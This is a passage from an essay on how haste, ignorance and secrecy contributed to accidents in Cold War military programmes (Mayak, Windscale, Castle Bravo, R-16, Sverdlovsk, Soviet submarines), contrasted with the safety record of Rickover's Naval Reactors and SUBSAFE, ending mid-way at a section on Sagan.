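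Belfield calls the race a mistake that may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Ord thinks it was reasonable to prevent Hitler from being the only leader with a bomb, though he adds that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German effort. Ord is more persuasive about the decision to start. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, a German experiment produced more neutrons than it absorbed, an important step towards a working reactor. An American official who assumed that Germany had given up would have been gambling on very little evidence. Belfield's estimate of a decade also depends on how much Congress would have spent on a bomb in peacetime, which nobody can know.

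The case for continuing at full speed became much weaker in November 1944, when an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test, and Oppenheimer later said the laboratory never worked harder to speed up its work than in the period after the surrender.

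Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to go home in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he left that December. In an account published 40 years later, he wrote that he had been shocked in March 1944 to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Officials told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

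Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but it differed from the original aim of building a bomb before Germany did, and Japan had no bomb programme that could plausibly have beaten the American one. The project never formally reconsidered its pace when its rationale changed.

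Some scientists stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms. Truman never saw the petition. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had earlier proposed telling the Soviet Union about the project to avoid a later arms race. According to Ord, Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill then blocked the plan. The plan would have revealed less than Churchill feared, because Soviet spies were already at Los Alamos.

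### The missile gap

The Soviet lead in the missile race of the 1950s, known as the "missile gap", was also imaginary. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected that by 1960 or 1961 the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles able to reach the United States. Ellsberg, then at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, was so sure a nuclear war was coming that he did not join the pension plan. He believed that Soviet leaders were seeking world conquest. When the true Soviet total emerged in 1961, he concluded that they probably were not, because they had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States.

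Belfield argues that the false alarm accelerated the spread of long-range missiles by about five years. That is possible, but the alarm did not start the American programme. President Eisenhower had given long-range missiles the highest national priority in 1955, two years before the Soviet satellite Sputnik caused the panic. He doubted the supposed missile gap, partly because of photographs from spy planes, and Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Air Force did.

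Belfield also says the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded, on 30 October 1961, in response to an American speech nine days earlier that had exposed Soviet weakness. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced the test on 17 October, four days before the speech. The speech may still have added to the tension before the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

In September 1961, photographs from the secret CORONA satellites helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, still more than the four missiles that Ellsberg remembered. The Kennedy administration knew by then that the missile gap was false, but it continued the build-up and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

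## What happened when other military programmes were rushed?

The Soviet Union and Britain rushed to build their first nuclear weapons to catch up with the United States, and both had serious accidents. The American hydrogen bomb tests and the Soviet missile and biological weapons programmes also had serious accidents. More time would probably have prevented several of these. Others happened mainly because of a gap in scientific knowledge or a simple mistake, and secrecy often did more harm than haste.

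### Mayak

Stalin wanted atomic bombs by 1948. Soldiers and prisoners began building a plutonium plant, now called Mayak, in the southern Urals in late 1945, and its first reactor started in June 1948. *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010) describes how the plant saved time by exposing its staff to more radiation. Workers were supposed to leave used fuel for more than 20 days before extracting the plutonium, so that the most intense radiation could fade, but they did not always wait. When pipes in the reactor corroded in January 1949, senior officials decided to save the reactor's uranium, and workers handled about 39,000 pieces of it. Soldiers who mopped up radioactive spills could receive 45 roentgens in three months, three times the plant's annual limit.

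The planners had neither the time nor the money to solve the problem of liquid waste. As a temporary measure, they allowed Mayak to pour up to 10 curies of radioactivity a day into the Techa, a small river from which most nearby villagers drank. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) Mayak actually released an average of about 4,300 curies a day, and the worst releases reached 100,000. The outlet had no flow meters, which officials justified by the need for secrecy.

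About 98% of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). The race to build the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, explains why Mayak opened without proper waste treatment. But most of the dumping happened after that test, when the government was demanding much more plutonium and the storage tanks were full.

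The engineers knew that people drank from the river. Kosenko, a doctor who treated many of them, later asked some of Mayak's operators why they had not at least dug wells for the villages. They said they had hoped the river would dilute the waste. Nobody measured the river's radioactivity until July 1951. A committee under the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov then told the plant to reduce the dumping, though not to stop it, and Mayak began sending much of its waste to a small lake instead.

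About 28,000 people lived in the riverside villages. The authorities evacuated 7,500 of them, but only from 1953, after they had received most of their dose. Doctors diagnosed 1,159 cases of chronic radiation sickness. A later review cast doubt on many of the diagnoses, because common local diseases cause similar symptoms and nobody had examined the villagers before the dumping began.

Officials banned the use of water from the Techa River but kept some of the orders secret and gave false reasons for others, such as bacteria from infected cattle. The villagers saw no reason to obey, and in 1953 collective farms laid new pipes to irrigate their fields from the river. Mayak's superiors proposed adding something harmless to the water to put people off drinking it, but the Health Ministry refused.

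Secrecy and production targets also endangered people inside the plant. In March 1953 a shift supervisor, Alexandr Karatygin, poured two containers of plutonium solution into another that he thought was empty. It already held five litres, and the mixture started a chain reaction. Karatygin lost both legs. A senior official later explained that managers kept unrecorded plutonium in reserve to cover any shortfall before their superiors noticed.

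The most dangerous waste went into underground steel tanks, which needed constant cooling. Several of the tanks' instruments failed within a few years, and in 1957 one tank lost its cooling. The water evaporated and left 70 to 80 tons of dry nitrate and acetate salts. A technician saw yellow smoke, and four workers went down to look for an electrical fault. They found the corridor very hot, turned on the ventilation and left. The salts exploded on 29 September, more than an hour after the technician saw the smoke, with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT.

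The explosion released 20 million curies of radioactivity, of which about 2 million drifted north-east over an area where 270,000 people lived. It killed nobody immediately, though later studies found a raised risk of cancer among those exposed. Officials moved 1,100 people out of the nearest villages within two weeks, which Kosenko says cut their dose by a factor of 15. About 9,000 others left between eight and eighteen months after the accident, when moving reduced their dose by only 6% to 24%.

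After the 1957 Kyshtym explosion, officials forbade villagers to drink from their wells but did not tell them why. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) lists among the sources on the disaster a local newspaper article about an "aurora", published a week after the explosion. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as science fiction. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989, according to IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*.

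### The Windscale fire

Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, staff at Windscale, in north-west England, found a fire in one of the two reactors that had made plutonium for Britain's first bombs. By then the government wanted a hydrogen bomb. It feared that an international ban on tests would come before it could test one, and it hoped that a successful test would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again, which Congress had forbidden in 1946.

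The new bomb programme needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. To make it, engineers put cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy that burns easily into reactors not designed for the purpose. Later cartridges held more of the alloy in a less protective casing. The engineers also trimmed the cooling fins on the aluminium cans that held the uranium fuel, because the aluminium absorbed neutrons needed for production.

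The reactor cores were made of graphite, which stores energy when neutrons knock its atoms out of place. British scientists learned this only after they had settled the design. To release the energy safely, operators had to heat the graphite gently from time to time, and by 1957 they were letting more energy build up between these treatments. They began the ninth treatment on 7 October. The next day they thought the core was cooling too soon and heated it again, but their thermometers were not in the hottest parts of the core, and they had no detailed manual for the procedure.

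The fire was burning by 10 October. Blowers meant to cool the core fed the fire with air, and carbon dioxide failed to put it out. On 11 October the deputy manager, Tom Tuohy, had water pumped into the reactor, although this risked an explosion. He then shut off the air, and the fire went out.

While workers were building the reactors' tall chimneys, the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding filters at the top. This was expensive and awkward, and people at the site called the filters "Cockcroft's Folly". In 1957 the filters made a great difference by catching much of the radioactive dust, though much of the radioactive iodine passed through as gas.

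Within days, officials banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of countryside, which kept a lot of radioactive iodine out of local children. People near Trinity had gone on drinking their milk. A 1988 British government estimate put the eventual toll at around 100 cancer deaths. Later studies of the people exposed have not found such an increase, but an increase that small would be hard to detect among the many cancers with other causes.

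Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's first bomb, ran the inquiry and reported on 26 October. His committee thought the second heating had most likely burst a can of uranium, but could not rule out that a lithium cartridge had caught fire first. A separate committee under Sir Alexander Fleck found that the Atomic Energy Authority had too few experienced staff for the work it had taken on.

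EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* notes that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept Penney's report secret. He was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the report would damage American confidence in Britain. On 8 November, the day of Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, the government published a shorter account that blamed poor instruments, weak organisation and errors of judgement by the staff, some of whom felt scapegoated. Penney's full report became public in January 1988, and a scientific journal later reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

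The secrecy had little effect on the milk ban, but it hampered later research. When official scientists first estimated how many cancers the fire had caused, in 1983, they left out polonium, a highly radioactive metal that Windscale had been making for bomb triggers. An outside researcher had to point out that the fire had released it.

### Castle Bravo

In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device the size of a building. After a Soviet test in August 1953, American officials urgently wanted a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. On 1 March 1954 they tested a compact design, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons), but it produced 15 megatons. Ord cites this misprediction as a warning about the wartime calculations on igniting the atmosphere.

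The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium when a neutron hit it, and that the tritium would fuse. They assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The extra tritium increased the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium. There is no sign that anyone involved challenged the assumption before the test. Four weeks later, a bomb with similar fuel produced 11 megatons instead of the predicted 4.

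But the bomb's unexpected power explains only part of the harm. The US Navy had evacuated the people of Rongelap, an atoll roughly 150 kilometres east of Bikini, before much smaller tests in 1946, but the task force did not evacuate them in 1954. The night before Bravo, forecasters reported that the winds were becoming less favourable, with some blowing towards Rongelap, but the commanders went ahead. Assuming fallout is proportional to a bomb's power, the expected 6-megaton explosion would still have given the islanders about 40% of the dose they received.

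Radioactive coral dust fell on 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. The Navy evacuated the people of Rongelap about two days later, by which time many were vomiting or had skin burns. Many of the children later developed thyroid tumours. In 2010, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from all the American tests in the Marshall Islands would cause about 170 extra cancers there, with Bravo responsible for a large share.

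The dust also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members became ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from a blood transfusion.

The United States kept the composition of the fallout secret because it could reveal how the bomb worked, so it did not give the doctors treating the crew a full account. Japanese scientists analysed the dust themselves, and Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, used their results to work out that much of the bomb's power came from splitting ordinary uranium. The secrecy made the victims harder to treat and did not protect the design for long. In 1957 American officials told the people of Rongelap that they could safely return. The islanders left again in 1985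 because they feared the remaining contamination.

### The R-16 explosion

Soviet leaders knew that they were behind the United States in long-range missiles, although American politicians worried about a missile gap in the Soviets' favour. The only Soviet long-range missile, the R-7, took many hours to prepare and could not stand fuelled for long. The R-16 was meant to replace it. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch the first R-16 before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November 1960.

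The R-16's fuel and its nitric acid mixture ignited on contact. They were so corrosive that a fuelled rocket had to fly within about two days or go back for an overhaul. On 23 October, with the first rocket fuelled on its pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, engineers found a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the rocket, which would have delayed the launch by weeks. By several accounts, some engineers wanted to do this, but the launch commission under Nedelin decided to repair the rocket on the pad while it was still fuelled.

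The next day perhaps 250 people were on or near the pad, many with no task there. Nedelin sat on a chair about 20 metres from the rocket, which made it hard for anyone else to insist on keeping a safe distance. To save time, the crew had already connected the second stage's batteries and broken the seals that kept its fuel from the engine. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switching device. This sent a signal that fired the second-stage engine, and the flame burned through the full tanks below it.

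A Russian commission in 1994 put the death toll at 78, including Nedelin, though some estimates are above 100. The rocket's designer, Mikhail Yangel, survived because he had gone to a bunker to smoke. The Soviet press reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials told families to say the same about their own relatives. Leonid Brezhnev, later the Soviet leader, ran a secret inquiry that punished nobody, on the grounds that those responsible had already suffered enough.

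Secrecy probably did little to increase the death toll in this case, since nearly everyone in danger worked at the site. The missile forces tightened their launch rules because of the inquiry's findings. The attempt to avoid a delay of weeks caused a longer one, since the next R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961, more than three months after the accident.

### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet germ weapons programme

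In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in his memoirs that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he visited the old American sites in 1991 and found no active programme. Like the Manhattan Project after 1944, the Soviet programme was competing against a country that was not developing the same weapons.

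The army made anthrax spores for weapons at its own plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people now called Yekaterinburg. The plant had production targets, but no particular deadline is known to have caused the accident. According to Alibek, a worker removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note, but a supervisor did not copy the warning into the logbook. The next shift started the machinery without the filter and did not notice for hours. Alibek heard this from others and dated it to Friday 30 March 1979, three days before the date best supported by scientific evidence. If his account is right, nobody objected to restarting the machinery because the next shift did not know the filter was missing.

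At least 66 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and police seized hospital records. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. They published their findings in 1993, which included chest damage showing that the victims had breathed in the spores.

In the early 1990s the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, led an investigation in Sverdlovsk. His team visited families and mapped where each victim had been during the day. Their 1994 paper in *Science* showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military plant. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April 1979. The team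 estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores, possibly only a few milligrams.

The Sverdlovsk accident shows most clearly how secrecy can lead to deaths. Inhaled anthrax often takes more than a week to cause illness, and some people in Sverdlovsk fell ill about six weeks after the release. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear. But the army did not warn civilian doctors, who began to see patients on 4 April and identified anthrax only about a week later. Vaccination did not start until mid-April. A warning on the first day could have saved many of those who died, although it would have revealed that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

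After the accident, Soviet officials moved anthrax production to a larger plant at Stepnogorsk, in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The move put fewer civilians at risk but increased the amount of anthrax the country could make.

### How much did haste matter?

A reasonable test of whether haste caused an accident is whether it would still have happened if the people in charge had taken more time. The R-16 explosion is the clearest case, because the engineers knew how to make the rocket safe and Nedelin's commission refused to wait. The dumping at Mayak is nearly as clear, because a later start would have allowed time to build waste storage or at least dig wells. However, the Soviet government valued villagers' lives so little that it might have used some of the extra time to make more plutonium.

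The 1957 tank explosion is a weaker example of harm from rushing. The plant faced no imminent deadline and had had several years to repair its instruments. The problem by then was neglect, although earlier haste had helped to create a plant that put output ahead of maintenance.

How far rushing caused the Windscale fire depends partly on which cartridge burned first. If it was a lithium cartridge, the demand for tritium led directly to the fire. If it was a uranium cartridge, that demand still helps explain why the fins were trimmed and the staff overworked. But the reactors stored energy in their graphite whatever they produced, and the operators did not understand this process well, so a slower programme would have been less likely to have a fire but could still have had one.

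More time would have corrected the estimate of Bravo's yield only if someone had thought to study lithium-7 more closely. But it could have prevented much of the exposure to fallout on Rongelap, since the task force could have waited for better wind or evacuated the island first. Alibek's account suggests that better record-keeping would have done more than a slower schedule to prevent the accident at Sverdlovsk.

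| Accident | Haste | Ignorance | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techa dumping, 1949–51 | Main cause | Engineers overestimated dilution | Villagers kept using the water |
| Mayak tank, 1957 | Indirect cause | Failed instruments hid the danger | Villagers got no explanation |
| Windscale, 1957 | Major cause | Major cause | Hid the full inquiry for 30 years |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Contributed to the fallout | Main cause of the excess power | Hampered treatment |
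| R-16, 1960 | Main cause | Minor | Hid the deaths, but probably added few |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Little evidence | Minor | Delayed treatment and cost lives |

These accidents cannot show how often rushed programmes fail, because the programmes involved are famous for having gone wrong. Some military programmes, including the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, have good safety records. None of the accidents was a global disaster. The largest contaminated thousands of square kilometres, but radioactive material does not multiply, and anthrax very rarely spreads between people.

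The Soviet Union also worked on smallpox, which spreads from person to person. In 1971 an outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, infected ten people and killed three. The first patient had been on a research ship that probably sailed too close to a smallpox weapons test, though some experts doubt this explanation. Health workers stopped the outbreak by isolating the town and vaccinating almost 50,000 people within weeks, which was possible because they already had a vaccine that worked.

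## Why did some military programmes keep a good safety record?

The American and Soviet navies raced each other to put nuclear reactors in submarines, which could then stay under water for months because a reactor needs no air. Both programmes were secret and hurried, but the US Navy has never reported a reactor accident, while the Soviet Navy had at least ten serious ones. *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) lists five in which a chain reaction began in a reactor that was supposed to be shut down, and five in which a submarine's reactor lost its cooling and the fuel overheated.

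### Rickover's organisation

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, took charge of the Navy's new nuclear power branch in August 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. He also held a post in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled reactor research, so neither the Navy nor the Commission could easily overrule him on its own. By law, the director of his organisation, now called Naval Reactors, serves for eight years, holds the Navy's top peacetime rank and has a senior position in the Department of Energy (Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). Most officers change jobs every two or three years, but a director who stays for eight will probably still be there when a shortcut causes trouble.

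Rickover was in a hurry too. His first submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955, less than seven years after he started. But engineers first built a full-size version of its reactor on land, and the crew began training in July 1952. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst while the *Nautilus* was in dock. The shipyard had fitted the wrong kind of pipe, and nobody could tell how much more of it was on board. Rickover had all the suspect pipes replaced, which delayed the ship's first voyage.

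Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join the programme, and his successors still do. According to Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the organisation's own account, operators spend 24 weeks in a classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor before they join a ship, where they must qualify again. Rickover wanted them to understand both how to carry out a procedure and why it worked.

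In 2003 Naval Reactors' headquarters had only about 380 staff, and some 50 people, including representatives at the shipyards, reported directly to the director. When a problem arises, the staff first work out which solutions are technically acceptable and only then consider cost and schedule. If they disagree, the director hears both sides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compared Naval Reactors with NASA after the loss of a space shuttle and its seven crew, adds that when nobody dissents, Naval Reactors' managers have to look for objections themselves. NASA's shuttle managers, by contrast, controlled both the schedule and the safety requirements, and could waive a requirement that was holding them up.

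Naval Reactors designs, approves and oversees its own reactors, and it does not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its record is therefore evidence that a military programme can stay safe without an outside regulator. But its director is not responsible for how many ships the fleet has at sea, and that kind of independence may matter more than having an outside regulator.

By August 2025 the organisation had operated 273 reactors for a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), according to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's news service. Luck is unlikely to explain its safety record. *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) estimated the risk of an accident at around one in 1,000 per reactor-year, based mostly on Soviet cases. At that rate the US Navy would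 have had about eight accidents, and the chance of having none would be roughly 1 in 2,000. Even at half that rate, the chance would be only 2%.

Both figures assume that the American record is complete. Ølgaard warns that more Western than Russian accidents may be missing from the public record, because by the 1990s researchers knew more about the Soviet fleet. Small leaks could have stayed secret, but a melted reactor would have been much harder to hide for 70 years from dockworkers, former crew members and the foreign ports that test their water after American ships visit.

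### K-19

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. On 4 July 1961 it was on exercise in the North Atlantic when a pipe in one of its two reactors cracked and the cooling water escaped. The reactor shut down automatically, but the fuel kept producing heat and reached about 800°C.

According to some of Ølgaard's sources, K-19 had no emergency cooling system because fitting one would have delayed the submarine. Another source told him that it had one, which failed. The crew improvised a cooling system from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment. Teams of three, wearing raincoats and gas masks, welded it together in the reactor compartment in shifts of five to ten minutes. It worked, but eight of them died of radiation sickness. Some Western estimates of the eventual toll are as high as 30.

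The pipe had probably been weak since the reactor's first pressure test, when the gauges were not working and the pressure rose to about 400 atmospheres, twice the safe limit. The captain, who was in charge of the test, did not report this, so nobody made repairs. Robertson, in *Beyond Chernobyl*, instead blames welders who damaged the pipe during construction. In either case, someone probably knew about a fault, or should have, before the submarine sailed. When Rickover found bad pipes on the *Nautilus*, he could delay the ship without asking the fleet's permission. A Soviet captain who reported a ruined reactor would have been delaying a submarine the country's leaders badly wanted.

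Even when Soviet crews objected, they could not make the fleet wait. In May 1968 the liquid-metal coolant in another submarine, K-27, needed cleaning, but the crew's superiors sent them on an exercise despite their protests. Impurities blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The US Navy had tried a liquid-metal reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but Rickover gave up the design because pressurised water worked better at sea.

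The Soviet Navy also repeated its mistakes. In February 1965, workers who had just refuelled the submarine K-11 lifted the reactor's lid too high. The control rods came up with it, and a chain reaction started. In August 1985, workers at Chazma Bay, near Vladivostok, did the same thing to another submarine, causing an explosion that threw fuel out of the hull and killed ten people. On both occasions, someone had wrongly positioned the beam meant to limit the lift.

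Secrecy may have made the repetition more likely. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said officials kept all information about K-19 secret until 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006). The American naval reactor programme is highly secret too, but Naval Reactors, the office that runs it, tells its own people about failures. Between 1996 and 2003 it taught more than 5,000 of them about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, an accident at another agency involving a different technology.

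The United States was also richer and had better factories, which might explain the difference without Rickover's influence. But the US Army had the same advantages, and its own small reactor programme had a fatal accident. In January 1961, during maintenance at SL-1, an Army reactor in Idaho, a soldier pulled out the central control rod by hand. This set off a chain reaction that destroyed the reactor and killed all three men on duty.

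### The loss of the *Thresher*

Rickover's authority covered the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher*, the US Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the probable cause to Congress in 2003 (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% of those were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

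One or more joints probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water then caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the power it needed to drive itself upwards. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice apparently blocked the pipes. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came before the flooding. Rickover's rules may have made things worse by requiring a slow restart to protect the reactor. Naval Reactors later introduced a faster restart procedure.

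The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it had set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The programme covers only what keeps water out and what gets a flooding submarine back to the surface. The Navy will not certify a submarine without a signed record of the material, work and tests for every critical part, however good the work was. Three separate offices share control. One manages cost and schedule, one sets the technical requirements and decides on exceptions, and one audits the work.

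Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had postponed the *Scorpion*'s full SUBSAFE work to keep it in service, although Sullivan says the evidence suggests that the programme would not have saved it. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Better submarines may explain some of the improvement, since only three of the 16 earlier losses came after the Second World War. But even at that postwar rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since 1963.

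The margin was hard to maintain. In the mid-1980s reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted to faking strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The fraud had gone on for about 30 years without the Navy's auditors noticing.

### Accidents with nuclear weapons

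The US armed forces were much less successful at preventing accidents with their nuclear weapons. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents from 1950 to 1980.

| Place and date | What happened | Effect on the weapons | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961 | A B-52 bomber broke up in flight | One of two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps | 3 |
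| Palomares, Spain, January 1966 | A B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling | Conventional explosives in two of four bombs went off and scattered plutonium | 7 |
| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | A cabin fire brought down a B-52 | Conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium | 1 |
| Damascus, Arkansas, September 1980 | A dropped tool pierced a Titan II missile's fuel tank, and the missile later exploded | The blast threw a 9-megaton warhead out of the silo, largely intact | 1 |

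None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. In a modern atomic bomb, conventional explosive squeezes a core of plutonium, and the explosive must go off at several points at almost the same moment. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off the explosive at any single point, as a crash might, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. In the early 1950s, crews kept the core separate until they needed it. When designers began to seal the core inside the weapon, tests showed that some designs were not one-point safe, and the laboratories had to change them. The bombs at Palomares and Thule behaved as the designers intended, though the crashes contaminated the land and ice with plutonium.

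One-point safety does not help if stray electricity fires all the detonators together. At Goldsboro, one bomb's parachute opened and its mechanisms began to work as if the crew had dropped it on a target. The bomb did not explode because a switch in the cockpit had not sent the final arming signal. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and catastrophe. He worried that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could have sent the same signal.

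In the early 1970s Sandia's engineers found a better way to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. They put a weapon's firing circuits behind a barrier that electricity can cross only through special switches, called strong links. These respond to a coded pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. The firing circuits also include weak links, parts that fail at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before the barrier gives way.

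Permissive action links deal with a different danger, the deliberate use of a nuclear weapon without authority. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these coded locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops helped to guard the weapons. The Air Force and Navy were slower to accept locks on weapons under their sole control, and the Navy's submarine missiles had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

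### Fixes that waited

The first bomb with the new electrical design entered service in 1977. Sandia had formally recommended in 1974 that the government modify or retire older weapons. Robert Peurifoy, the engineer behind the recommendation, spent much of the next 16 years arguing for it. Modifications cost money that the services wanted for new weapons, and took weapons out of service while technicians worked on them. In June 1990, after newspaper reports and pressure from Congress, the Defense Secretary took one of the most worrying older weapons, a short-range missile, off bombers that stood ready for take-off.

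The armed forces also reasonably feared that safety devices would stop weapons from working. The warhead on the first Polaris submarine missiles was not naturally one-point safe, so its designers put a neutron-absorbing wire in the core that a motor pulled out during arming. The wire became brittle with age and could break. In the mid-1960s the Navy discovered that perhaps three-quarters of these warheads might have failed to explode. A commander whose main job was to deter a Soviet attack could see such a failure as a greater danger than an accident. But this fear does not explain the 16-year wait for a design already used on newer bombs.

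The services could also have reduced the opportunities for accidents. The Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock in the 1960s so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. It cut back these flights after the accident at Palomares but ended them only after the one at Thule, two years later.

### Good design or luck?

*Broken Arrow Nuclear Weapon Accidents* attributes the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion to the safeguards in American weapons. There is good evidence for this. At Palomares and Thule, the conventional explosives in six bombs detonated without producing a significant nuclear yield, and at Goldsboro the safety switch worked.

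The journalist Eric Schlosser, whose *Command and Control* (2013) recounts the Damascus accident, thinks luck also mattered a great deal. Three days before that accident, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground in North Dakota. A strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons for almost three hours. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told senators that a different wind could have caused a disaster, mainly by spreading plutonium.

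There were too few accidents to settle the matter. If each of the 32 had carried a 9% risk of a nuclear explosion, the chance of having no nuclear explosion would still have been about 1 in 20. The true risk was probably far lower, and it was zero where a bomb had no core on board. But confidence that the risk was low comes from engineers' tests and calculations, because the accident record alone could never show that a weapon met a standard of one in a million.

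### Perrow and the high-reliability school

Two groups of social scientists disagree about what a record like this means. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will occasionally have serious accidents, however well people manage them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks. Perrow also thought such technologies require contradictory kinds of management. People on the spot need to improvise when unexpected faults occur, but tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience.

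A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to have avoided major accidents. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. On US aircraft carriers, they watched young crews land jets on a moving deck every minute or so with few serious accidents. They found that leaders put safety first, people checked one another's work, and crews trained constantly. Crews followed the chain of command in routine work, but any sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing.

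Naval Reactors fits the high-reliability account well, but Perrow could also explain its success. Its reactors are small and fairly simple, and they can stabilise after a disturbance without immediate action by the crew. Rickover made the technology less complex and less tightly coupled, and he also trained people to handle it. The Columbia board used both theories. It thought NASA should believe that people can prevent accidents, but it also warned that extra layers of protection can cause new failures.

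### Sagan's test

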